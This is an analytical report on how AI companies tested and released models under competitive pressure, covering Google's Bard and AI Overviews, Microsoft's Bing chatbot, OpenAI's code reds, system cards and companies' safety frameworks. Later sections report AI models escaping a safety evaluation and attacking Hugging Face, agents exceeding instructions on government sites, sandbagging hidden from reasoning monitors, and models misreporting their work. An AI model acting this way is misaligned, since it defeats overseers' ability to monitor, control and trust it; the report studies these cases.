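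Being behind gave Microsoft a motive to complain, but some of the complaint may have been right. In 2019 the European Commission fined Google €1.49 billion over exclusive advertising contracts with websites, although an EU court annulled the fine in 2024. Unlike Ford's lobbying, the complaint had nothing to do with safety rules. There is also no sign that Microsoft's long lag in search made it less careful, but search engines then had no close equivalent of a crash test to measure this.

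### What Google's leaders believed

Google had chatbots well before ChatGPT came out. In 2020 it announced Meena, then decided it was too risky to release. By August 2022 it was letting some people try a limited version of a successor, LaMDA. That December an employee asked at a staff meeting whether Google had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI work, answered that Google had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the risk to its reputation, according to Entrepreneur.

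OpenAI had released ChatGPT on 30 November. Within weeks Google's management declared a "code red", as Grant and Metz first reported in the New York Times. One executive described the company's response as make or break for its future. Management feared that people would ask a chatbot instead of searching. Building its own chatbot might not solve the problem, even if it worked perfectly, because people who get a complete answer have less reason to click on advertisements, which brought in more than 80% of Google's revenue.

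Google's leaders therefore had reason to believe they were behind in releasing a product, but not in the underlying research. Google researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, and Grant and Metz wrote that Google already had a chatbot that could rival ChatGPT. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, redirected many teams to new AI products, including staff from Trust and Safety. It isn't clear whether the Trust and Safety staff worked on making the products safe or on releasing them.

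### A lower bar for release

The most detailed evidence on Google's reviews comes from a slide presentation that the New York Times obtained and described in a January 2023 article, reprinted by Khaleej Times. Google had set up a "Green Lane" to get faster approval from the staff who checked whether its AI was fair and ethical. It planned to find ways for development teams to review their own work, and to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept in a release. Its standards also varied by product. For a planned demonstration of search with a chatbot, the priorities were factual accuracy, safety and removing misinformation. For other products, Google would try to curb problems such as hateful or dangerous content rather than prevent them.

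Google scored products on their readiness for release, according to a Bloomberg article reprinted by Insurance Journal as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). At a meeting in December 2022, Jen Gennai, who led the group that reviewed AI products, said that a fairness score of 80% or 85%, rather than 99%, might be enough for a launch. Child safety still needed 100%. Employees said Google's leaders thought the public would forgive a product's faults if the company called it an experiment.

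Kent Walker, Google's chief lawyer, told the executives on its technology review council that releasing AI was the company's priority. In a recording the New York Times reviewed, Gennai recalled his message as "What are your concerns? Let's get in line." Some of the executives replied that they would maintain safety standards, according to *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, Communications Today's reprint of the newspaper's April 2023 report.

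Few other companies have left such direct evidence that fear of a competitor led managers to relax their standards for releasing products. Unlike the interviews about Nokia, the slides and recorded remarks date from the weeks when managers were making the decisions. But journalists got much of this material from employees who were unhappy with the changes, and staff who thought the old process was too slow had less reason to leak.

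Google's review process already depended heavily on managers choosing to use it before the code red weakened it. Google wrote in *An update on our work in responsible innovation* that a team "can request" a review under its AI principles before launch, and two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews were almost entirely voluntary except for research papers and the cloud business. Google had also pushed out both leaders of its ethical AI team by February 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT.

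### Bard

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, a day before Microsoft unveiled its own. In *An important next step on our AI journey* (Pichai, 2023), the company promised to begin with trusted testers and to make sure that Bard's answers met "a high bar for quality, safety and groundedness". An advertisement released with the announcement showed Bard saying that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had done in 2004. Reuters pointed out the mistake, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost $100 billion in market value in a day, according to the South China Morning Post's *Google’s ChatGPT rival Bard gives wrong answer in ad, sending shares diving*.

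Anybody at Google could have caught this error with an ordinary search, so the error suggests a rushed announcement more than a weakness in safety testing. Microsoft's demonstration also had errors, including wrong figures from a clothing company's earnings report, but they got little attention for about a week. Google responded that its mistake showed the importance of rigorous testing, and Pichai asked employees to spend two to four hours each trying Bard. Mollman (2023) reported that managers at a staff meeting in early March presented Bard as something other than a search tool.

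Employees who tested Bard found worse problems. One called it "a pathological liar". Others found that its advice on landing a plane would lead to a crash and that its answers about scuba diving could cause serious injury or death. Nearly 7,000 people viewed an internal message asking Google not to launch Bard.

In March, two members of Gennai's team recommended blocking the release. According to two people familiar with the process, Gennai removed the recommendation from their report and played down the risks. She told the New York Times that the reviewers weren't supposed to decide whether an experiment should go ahead, and that she had corrected mistakes and added risks to the list. She told Bloomberg that she then passed the analysis to senior leaders, who approved a limited launch.

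Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March, with disclaimers and filters. It also added a button for checking answers with an ordinary search (Murray, 2023). Pichai said at the time that made-up answers were expected, since nobody in the field had solved the problem. Some employees thought that Google had tested Bard enough and that it was safer than competing chatbots.

In 2020 Google decided that its chatbot Meena was too risky to release. In 2023 it released another chatbot, Bard, against its reviewers' advice. The two decisions aren't perfectly comparable, because Bard was a different system and its launch was limited, but Google had clearly become willing to accept more risk.

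### Microsoft's chatbot

Microsoft was still far behind in search, but its investment in OpenAI had put it ahead of Google in releasing a chatbot. It told investors that each percentage point of the search advertising market was worth about $2 billion a year. It also had much less search revenue than Google to lose if a chatbot gave embarrassing answers.

Microsoft had several warnings before the launch. About nine months earlier, its ethicists and other employees had written that the technology could spread disinformation and weaken critical thinking. In November 2022 a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that a test version was rude and misbehaving. Microsoft did test for harm. In a document on its approach to responsible AI, it describes using "state-of-the-art methods" before release to identify, measure and reduce possible harms (Microsoft, 2023).

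The public version still went wrong within days. Engadget's *Microsoft explains Bing's bizarre AI chat behavior* reported that it called a user "unreasonable and stubborn" for correcting it. A long conversation with it unsettled the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose so much that he couldn't sleep, according to GeekWire. In *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week, Microsoft blamed sessions of 15 or more questions and admitted that it had not fully expected people to use the chatbot for entertainment. Microsoft then limited users to five questions per session and 50 a day, and began raising the limits four days later.

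Microsoft's testers seem to have prepared for people asking a search engine questions, but users also wanted to chat. More time might have revealed this, especially if somebody had followed up the complaint from India. But the race that ChatGPT set off can't explain all of Microsoft's choices, because some came before ChatGPT's release. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, decided in summer 2022 that the technology was ready, and in October the company moved most of its Ethics and Society team to other groups. It laid off the rest in March 2023 but said that hundreds of other employees still worked on ethics.

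In March, the Microsoft executive Sam Schillace wrote in an email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry about things the company could fix later. He argued that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long run, even though its head start is sometimes only a matter of weeks. Microsoft had already launched its chatbot by then, and Google had only just done so or was about to. So Schillace was arguing for speed at a company that was ahead of Google in releasing a chatbot, though behind it in search.

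### AI Overviews

On 14 May 2024 Google began showing AI-written answers, called AI Overviews, above ordinary search results for everyone in the United States. Some answers included advice to eat rocks or put glue on pizza. The rock advice apparently came from a satirical article, and the glue advice from an old joke on the forum Reddit.

Google had tested the feature on volunteers for about a year and had trouble with its accuracy throughout, according to Axios' *Big tech companies trip in race to take AI mainstream* (2024). A lack of testing time therefore does not explain the errors well. Google either missed this kind of error or thought it rare enough to accept. Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, wrote on 30 May that the company had made more than a dozen technical improvements, including better detection of nonsensical questions and less reliance on satire and forum posts. She also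 said that many of the screenshots people shared were fake.

Competition may still have affected the decision. OpenAI had demonstrated a new model the day before, and Google wanted to show that it could put AI into its main product. But no leaked document comparable to those from 2022 and 2023 links the launch to fear of a competitor. In its January 2023 slides, Google planned its highest standard of accuracy for search, but sixteen months later its best-known mistakes appeared on the search page.

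Another of Google's failures that year came from a safety measure. In February 2024, its Gemini model produced historically inaccurate pictures of people, partly because Google had tuned it to show a diverse range of people without allowing for cases where that made no sense. A researcher counting embarrassing launches would group this with the answers about glue and rocks, although here Google had put effort into reducing bias and done it badly.

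### Was Google behind?

Google kept its lead in search itself after chatbots arrived. The analytics firm StatCounter estimated Google's share of the world market at about 92% when ChatGPT appeared and about 90% three years later, while Bing's share rose from about 3% to 4%. Google's annual search revenue grew from $162 billion in 2022 to $198 billion in 2024. In the spring of 2023, Google reportedly went into a "panic" because Samsung was considering Bing as the default search engine on its phones (Fortune, 2023), but Samsung kept Google.

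However, market share may not reflect the threat that worried Google's leaders. If someone asks ChatGPT a question instead of searching for the answer, the question isn't counted as a search, and Google's share of the remaining searches can stay the same.

In the American antitrust case over search, a judge had to decide how strong Google's competitors were. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, partly by paying to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. He found at the time that AI could not yet replace the basic parts of a search engine. In his ruling on remedies in September 2025, he wrote that generative AI had changed the course of the case. He thought AI companies were better placed to compete with Google than any traditional search company had been in decades, except perhaps Microsoft. He banned exclusive contracts and ordered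 Google to share some search data with competitors, but refused to make it sell its Chrome browser.

The witnesses had reasons to exaggerate the threat, as Sprint's executives did when they wanted to merge. Google could hope for milder remedies if AI companies looked like strong competitors, and Apple wanted to keep receiving Google's payments of about $20 billion a year. Apple's Eddy Cue testified in May 2025 that searches in its Safari browser had fallen for the first time the month before, and he blamed AI. Google replied that its total searches were still growing, including those from Apple devices.

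Google was in fact behind in chatbots, probably by more than its leaders first thought. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, said in January 2023 that OpenAI's technology wasn't necessarily better than Google's, but that two years of feedback from human users had given OpenAI a real advantage, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023). OpenAI's GPT-4 then led Epoch's index for about a year. By its own analysis, Google also trailed in safety tools that identify hateful, sexual or violent content, judging by the figures OpenAI had published for its tools. Google planned to speed up releases anyway.

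Google caught up slowly. In October 2025 the Gemini app had 650 million monthly users, while ChatGPT had 800 million *weekly* users (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). By that December, Google's models were strong enough that OpenAI declared its own code red. On 28 October 2026, Alphabet said Gemini had passed 1 billion monthly users (PPC Land). OpenAI was still ahead, having announced 1.2 billion weekly users a month earlier.

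Google's leaders may still have been right to fear for search. In response, they redirected thousands of people, merged the company's two AI laboratories and put AI into search. Google might have lost more if they hadn't.

### Had Google been too careful?

Many people at Google thought the code red corrected a mistake. Employees had sent memos for years about adding chat to search, and some were frustrated that the company held back its best AI for fear of bad publicity. Gaurav Nemade, who had worked on Google's chatbots until 2020, told Bloomberg he saw positive changes coming out of the code red. Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, made a similar complaint about his own company's chatbot, BlenderBot, which was released three months before ChatGPT. He said it was boring "because it was made safe".

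Google also gained new information from ChatGPT's release. More than a million people tried ChatGPT in five days, and most put up with its mistakes. A manager who had held back a chatbot mainly to protect the company's reputation could reasonably conclude that the danger was smaller than it had seemed. OpenAI's stated approach was to release products to learn how people misuse them, and Microsoft's trouble with long conversations shows that internal tests miss some problems. Bard's advice on flying and diving caused no known injuries.

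Some of Google's earlier caution may have had little to do with safety. Timnit Gebru, whom Google had forced out of its ethical AI team, said the company had been slow because it lacked a strong enough business reason to risk its reputation. A company that cared only about profit would also have stopped waiting once ChatGPT made launching more profitable.

Pichai's account of the timing is ambiguous. He said in 2025 that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot a few months later, and that the chatbot still had a lot of issues when ChatGPT came out. If he meant a few months after ChatGPT, Bard launched about when it would have anyway, and the code red hardly changed the date. If he meant a few months after Bard, Google gave up a few months it could have spent fixing those issues.

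If Google was only correcting excessive caution, it should have relaxed the checks that protected its image and kept the ones that protected people. It did keep the 100% standard for child safety. But employees who tested Bard had warned that its advice could lead to plane crashes and diving deaths, and Google released it within weeks.

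## How AI companies test and release models when they think they trail

Google's release of Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025 alarmed OpenAI, as ChatGPT had alarmed Google three years earlier. The model led many benchmarks, and Google put it into Search the same day. Sam Altman warned OpenAI's staff to expect "rough vibes" and "temporary economic headwinds". On 1 December he sent another memo, declaring a "code red". "We are at a critical time for ChatGPT," he wrote, according to Goldman, who relied on a report by The Information.

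### What the code red changed

The memo mostly moved people and computing power between products. According to The Decoder's *Altman memo*, OpenAI delayed advertising, AI agents for shopping and health, and Pulse, a service that writes personalised briefings. The resources went to ChatGPT's behaviour and, more urgently, to image generation, where Google had a popular new tool. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) confirmed the memo through separate sources. Keegan's *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Altman also paused work on AGI and the video app Sora.

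In these accounts, safety testing is not among the things Altman delayed or sped up, but journalists quoted only parts of the memo. Delaying the agents may have temporarily lowered the risk to users, since an agent can spend money or act on its own mistakes.

One reported instruction did bear on safety. Altman wanted OpenAI to make better use of signals from users, such as their ratings of ChatGPT's answers, according to the Wall Street Journal. Inside Telecom's *OpenAI Races Ahead in a Code Red Push for GPT-5.2* reported that some staff were worried, because earlier versions had become too agreeable when OpenAI trained them heavily on such signals. In April 2025, OpenAI had withdrawn an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it flattered people and encouraged bad ideas. OpenAI later admitted that some expert testers had felt something was off, but that it had launched the update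 anyway because other tests and users' reactions looked good.

OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, described the code red as routine. He called it "a way of forcing company focus" that many businesses use from time to time, and said it was refreshing at a company doing "a bazillion things" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says ‘code red’ will force the company*). Lightcap was speaking at a business conference and had customers to reassure, but OpenAI had declared code reds before, over the Chinese company DeepSeek and over Anthropic's Claude (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025, *Inside OpenAI’s fragile lead in the AI race*). OpenAI planned for this one to last eight weeks, longer than usual because of the holidays, and to end with another release in late January. An employee who worked on ChatGPT described the mood as focused but not panicked.

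The earlier code reds support Lightcap's account, but OpenAI may also have declared them because it often feels threatened. Someone briefed on OpenAI's thinking told Kahn and colleagues that Altman treats a new competitor like a pandemic, to be fought before it can spread.

How far behind OpenAI was depended on the measure. ChatGPT still had far more users than Gemini, but visits to its website had fallen for the second time that year, while visits to Gemini's had risen by 14% in a month. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, estimated that Anthropic had 40% of the business market, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. OpenAI disputed these figures and pointed out that Menlo has invested in Anthropic.

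Altman's memo also told staff that OpenAI would release a new reasoning model the following week, and that the model beat Gemini 3 in the company's internal tests. He seems to have thought that OpenAI's public models trailed but that it had already built a leading one. A company in that position can catch up just by releasing its model, so each extra week of testing keeps it behind for another week.

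### Did OpenAI test GPT-5.2 less?

OpenAI released that model, GPT-5.2, on 11 December, ten days after the memo. Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025) reported that executives denied that the release was a response to Gemini 3. Kahn's *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (2025) reported that Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said the code red had helped but was not why the model came out that week. She also said that OpenAI releases models only when it is confident it has followed its safety protocols.

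The dates partly support her. Some business customers had been trying GPT-5.2 for "several weeks", and Kahn infers that OpenAI finished the model before the code red. One outside tester had access from 25 November. OpenAI therefore can't have built the model in response to the memo, but it could still have moved the launch up. The Verge had reported a few days earlier that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.2 later in December but brought it forward because of competition.

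The Wall Street Journal also reported that some employees asked for more time to improve the model and that executives overruled them. *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*, a review of the model, notes that the report could describe a reckless push or just three people out of 25 who wanted another few weeks. The employees may have wanted to make the model faster or more pleasant to talk to, which has little to do with safety. The reviewer saw no sign of recklessness but doubted that a company releasing a model every month could give each one proper attention. That pace began before the code red, since OpenAI had released GPT-5.1 six days before Gemini 3.

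Schmitter was harsher, writing in an opinion article about the code red that user safety "isn't in the equation". But a quick release doesn't show that OpenAI skipped any tests, and the company published a system card for GPT-5.2 on the day it released the model.

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the safeguards for GPT-5.2 as largely the same as those for the two previous models. GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-5.1 in tests about suicide, mental health and emotional reliance on the chatbot. It was deceptive in 1.6% of real conversations sampled before release, a significantly lower rate than GPT-5.1's. The faster version, GPT-5.2 Instant, was worse than its predecessor at resisting some tricks that people use to get forbidden answers. OpenAI said it would look into this for future updates, so it released the model knowing about the weakness.

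OpenAI added a section to GPT-5.2's system card on 24 April 2026, 134 days after the model's release. The section covers how well a second AI system can spot misbehaviour by reading the model's written reasoning. On average, GPT-5.2 was somewhat harder to monitor this way than GPT-5. In some tests it deliberately underperformed, and its written reasoning didn't reveal this. One of the two sets of tests comes from a paper published in 2026, so OpenAI may have been applying new methods to an old model rather than running tests it had skipped in its hurry.

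No source shows that OpenAI cut safety testing for GPT-5.2, but none gives the number of days it spent on safety tests, so a modest cut would not be detectable from them. The release did restore OpenAI's standing on some measures. For example, *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* reports that GPT-5.2 tied with Gemini 3 Pro at 62 on Artificial Analysis' coding index.

### Hurrying from the front

The best evidence that OpenAI shortened its testing comes from periods when it was ahead of the rivals it was worried about. The clearest example is GPT-4o, released on 13 May 2024. ChatGPT was then far more popular than Google's chatbot, and OpenAI's models were competing with Anthropic's for first place. The Wall Street Journal reported that executives wanted to unveil GPT-4o before Google's annual developer conference, which began the next day. They gave safety staff nine days for the tests, and the staff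 worked 20-hour days and had no time to check their results.

Employees told the Washington Post that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. A company spokesperson said OpenAI hadn't cut corners, but conceded the launch had been stressful. A member of the team responsible for the safety tests said the team had completed them, and that the company was rethinking how it ran them.

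The Wall Street Journal reported that a further analysis after the release found that GPT-4o exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion, the ability to talk people into changing their beliefs. The system card, published 87 days after the model, is milder and rates persuasion as just inside the "medium" band. OpenAI's rules at the time allowed it to release medium-risk models. The rushed tests therefore probably missed something, but OpenAI might well have released the model on the same terms even if the tests had caught it.

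OpenAI hurried again in April 2025, with its reasoning model o3. The Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week for their safety checks, compared with six months for GPT-4 two years earlier. One person who tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its process more efficient. This is plausible and would make the number of days a poor measure of safety effort, but it is a less convincing answer to the outside testers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote that it had tested o3 in a relatively short time and that more work would probably have revealed more.

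When DeepSeek's R1 model caused a stir in January 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". A few days later he told users that OpenAI would keep making better models but would have less of a lead than in previous years. So he thought OpenAI was ahead but that others were getting close. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader in that situation takes risks. Similarly, NASCAR drivers crashed more often when others were close behind them in the standings.

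### Eight releases compared

The table covers eight releases from 2025 and 2026. Where there is no statement by a manager, the second column gives an outside measure, which may differ from what the managers believed.

| Model and release date | Position beforehand | Safety testing time | System card or equivalent | Complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25 March 2025 | Behind in chatbot users, according to Pichai | Unknown | 22 days later | No safety report at launch |
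| Meta Llama 4, 5 April 2025 | Behind; Meta had set up teams to study DeepSeek | Unknown | Same day, brief on safety | Ranking used a different version |
| OpenAI GPT-4.1, 14 April 2025 | Ahead, but by less than before, according to Altman | Unknown | None | No safety report |
| OpenAI o3, 16 April 2025 | The same | Under a week for some testers | Same day | Too little time to test |
| xAI Grok 4, 9 July 2025 | Ahead, according to Musk | Unknown | 42 days later | No safety report at launch |
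| OpenAI GPT-5.2, 11 December 2025 | Behind Gemini 3 in public, ahead in internal tests | Unknown; customers had it for several weeks | Same day, with a section added later | Releases too frequent for proper checks |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | No statement; behind Anthropic in revenue | Unknown | Dated 3 September | A senator asked OpenAI to reconsider |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November 2026 | No statement; Claude Fable 5.2 had just taken the top score | Unknown | Same day | Hard to monitor; leaves out problems when reporting its work |

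Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro fits the claim best. CNBC reported that in December 2024 Pichai told staff they had work to do to close the gap with ChatGPT. Google said it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release but hadn't published a report because the model was "experimental". Its leaders had also found that label useful for Bard. In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking an international promise to be open about its safety tests. Google published the model card for Gemini 3 on the day of release. By then it had caught up, but it had also faced eight months of criticism, and either could explain the change.

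Grok 4 is evidence against a simple link between rank and openness. Elon Musk had called its predecessor the smartest AI on Earth, yet xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report, which researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic called irresponsible. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities, and the model card xAI published in August included results from such tests. xAI had therefore run tests that outsiders complained were missing, though outsiders couldn't check how thorough they were. Musk's boast is also weak evidence of what he believed, since Nokia's case showed that a company's public confidence can differ from what its leaders privately think.

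Meta, which knew it was behind, may have cut corners in how it presented its model's performance. The Information reported that Meta had postponed Llama 4 at least twice because the model was disappointing at reasoning and mathematics. When Meta released it, the high rank it advertised on a popular leaderboard belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation. Yann LeCun, who had left the company by then, said in January 2026 that the results had been "fudged a little bit". Meta made its model look better than it was, which misled customers and competitors but is weak evidence about whether it tested for harm.

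Eight releases are too few to show whether a pattern exists. Even if four of the companies had felt behind and four ahead, and all three late or missing cards had come from those that felt behind, chance alone would produce that result about one time in 14. In fact, one of the three came from a company that said it was behind, one from a company whose chief executive thought it was ahead, and one from a company that boasted of being ahead.

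Five of the eight models also come from OpenAI, which published cards for four of them around the time of release, whether it thought it was ahead or behind. It published none for GPT-4.1, which it said was not a frontier model. xAI also hadn't published a card for Grok 3 when it released the model. Company habit explains the timing of the cards at least as well as rank does.

The column on testing time, which matters most, is nearly empty. The figure for o3 comes from people who worked on its tests and talked to a newspaper. Reporters have covered OpenAI very closely and many of its former employees speak in public, so rushed tests there are more likely to be exposed than at xAI or Meta. If two companies treated their testers the same way, the one whose staff kept quiet would look better in this table.

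### Companies that waited

In September 2026, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had delayed its Muse AI agent for several months to make sure it was safe and secure, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had the strongest public models at the time, so Meta was probably behind and had something to lose by waiting.

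Zuckerberg's word is the only evidence that safety was the reason for the delay, and the claim supported an argument he was making. Dario Amodei had just proposed that AI companies coordinate a slowdown, and Altman and Musk had supported him. Zuckerberg replied that each company could slow down on its own if it needed to, and offered Meta's delay as an example. "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would," he wrote. Agents are also hard to get working, so Meta may have needed the same months to fix other faults even without the security work.

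Apple said less about safety when it postponed its new Siri. In June 2024 it announced a version of the voice assistant that would use people's messages and calendars to answer questions and carry out tasks in apps. In March 2025 it put the release off until the following year. Bloomberg reported that the head of the Siri team had told staff the new features worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, later said the first design couldn't reach the quality customers expected.

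Quality and safety overlap here, because an assistant that sends the wrong message a fifth of the time is annoying and occasionally dangerous. The programmer Simon Willison guessed that Apple was also worried about attacks in which a stranger hides instructions in an email for the assistant to follow, though Apple hasn't confirmed this.

Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, knew the company was late to AI. In August 2025 he told employees that Apple had rarely been first, and that there had been smartphones before the iPhone. A manager who thinks this way has less reason to rush, like a team with low enmity in the race models. Like Honda, Apple looked for a partner when it was behind, and in January 2026 it agreed to base its new Siri on Google's Gemini.

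Companies that are ahead sometimes wait too, as Anthropic did when it restricted access to Mythos Preview.

### The model OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI twice paused training in 2026 and then cancelled a finished model. The trouble began in July, when its models broke out of a safety evaluation and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI also had early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. In an 18 August statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI gave both as reasons for strengthening its safeguards.

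For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its newest models meant for release. Some of this work had resumed by the time of the statement, but the largest planned run was still on hold, according to Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report by the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai. OpenAI also moved resources to safety, which Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, described as a response to the escaped model. A new monitoring system was meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring would use about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

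That is a real sacrifice for a company short of computing power, and OpenAI made it while its investors were complaining that it trailed. OpenAI's revenue had grown by 18% in a quarter to $6.7 billion, while Anthropic had taken in more than $11.5 billion. Altman said the pause would affect later models but that OpenAI still expected to release a new one soon. Liu also quotes sceptics who suspected that companies might use safety to explain away training runs that had gone badly, and an outsider can't easily tell whether a company is doing this.

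OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra early the next month. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes outside tests by Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, and by the British AI Security Institute. Senator Chris Van Hollen asked the company to reconsider the release and said in a post on 29 September that he was still waiting for answers. A forum user, lamplighter (2026), reproduced the post in *OpenAI Scraps Rollout of New Model over Safety Concerns*.

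The second pause came on 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites over the summer. In one case they found keys that software developers use to get data from the Department of Education, though they gathered only public information. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again.

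Three days later OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks without help. But *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It was also worse about pushing ahead without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont called this a delay, but OpenAI told Zeff it would work on the safety of later models instead, and the next version it released was GPT-6.2.

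This is better evidence than the Muse delay because OpenAI named the model, the planned month and the faults, and had something nearly ready to sell. It is less clear that OpenAI thought it was behind. GPT-6 Astra had come out weeks before, and evaluators disagreed about whether it or Anthropic's best public model was ahead. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also launched two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before. OpenAI therefore lost less by skipping one update than it would have lost by withholding a flagship in December 2025.

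OpenAI was also under unusual outside pressure. It announced the halt on the eve of a meeting between AI executives and President Trump, after a summer of reports about out-of-control AI agents. Several researchers welcomed the decision in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Fazl Barez, of the University of Oxford, added that such choices shouldn't rest only on a company's voluntary process and called for independent oversight. Andrea Baronchelli, of City St George's, thought it odd that anyone debated the matter, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

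OpenAI was less cautious in its next decision, releasing GPT-6.2 Astra eight days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came out. It published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) the same day. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) notes that the model was OpenAI's first release with a "High" rating for AI self-improvement, meaning roughly that it could do much of an AI researcher's work, and that it was rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet.

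Eight days is too short to build such a model, and OpenAI had probably planned the release before it saw Anthropic's. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a critical review of the system card, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended. OpenAI released the model even though it showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, was better in some tests at hiding things from a monitor that read its reasoning, and was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work.

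That last fault resembles one of the two that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. Without both models' scores on the same test, it is impossible to tell whether OpenAI had mostly fixed the problem by November or had become more willing to accept it.

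## Safety promises and safety budgets at AI companies

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have each published a safety framework, a policy that sets out which safeguards are needed for which dangerous capabilities. Most of these policies now allow for the fact that a competitor may be less careful. OpenAI's written standards can change in response to competitors' behaviour, which makes it harder to tell whether the company relaxed its standards in November 2026.

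### When a competitor has weaker safeguards

The case for such an exception rests on marginal risk, meaning the danger a new model adds to what already exists. Suppose one company has released a model that can plan cyberattacks, with few safeguards. If a second company blocks such requests on its equally capable model, attackers can use the first model instead, so the second company's strictness prevents little harm. But models are seldom exactly equal, and the second may be cheaper, easier to get or better at some attacks. And if every company reasons this way, they all end up with safeguards as weak as those of the least careful company.

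xAI hardly needs an exception. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which collects grades from independent experts, reports that xAI has no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a decision about release. The other four companies have rules that could bind them.

| Company and date of framework | Can a competitor's behaviour lower a safeguard? | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
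| OpenAI, April 2025 | Yes, if the competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it adds little risk overall, and stay more protective than the competitor |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Yes, for advanced models | Publish a comparison with competitors; the board and an oversight trust must approve if the argument is important to the decision |
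| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Yes, weaker safeguards on other public models count in favour of release | An internal body must find the remaining risk acceptable |
| Meta, April 2026 | No explicit exception in its rules on thresholds and release | Meta may re-evaluate safeguards as industry practices change |
| xAI | Little to relax, according to the Future of Life Institute | None that bind |

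Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company considers other public models when it judges whether people could misuse its own, for example to build biological weapons. It can also accept weaker protection against model theft if other companies protect similar models no better. Google argues that some safeguards do society little good unless the whole industry adopts them. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, finds that the governance section is thin and that the framework still relies on internal judgement. OpenAI promised to announce any use of its exception, but Google could use its own without outsiders knowing.

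Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* measures danger against a world without frontier AI, so a competitor's release shouldn't by itself make Meta's model look safer. However, a model can be rated "critical", the highest risk level, because it would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, and it might lose that rating once a competitor's model could do the same. Meta would still need safeguards before release. Meta has also weakened a rule unrelated to competitors. Its first framework, from February 2025, called for it to stop developing a critical model, but the new one lets development continue if Meta finds the risks acceptable.

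Most of these exceptions depend on how careful a competitor is, so even a company in the lead could use them by citing a reckless competitor with a weaker product, provided that product was dangerous enough. Similarly, the clearest pattern in the AI race game was that players copied a rival's unsafe move.

### OpenAI's clause on competitors

OpenAI added its clause on 15 April 2025, the day after it released GPT-4.1 and the day before it released o3. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the clause as a way to respond to "shifts in the frontier landscape" and gives little further explanation.

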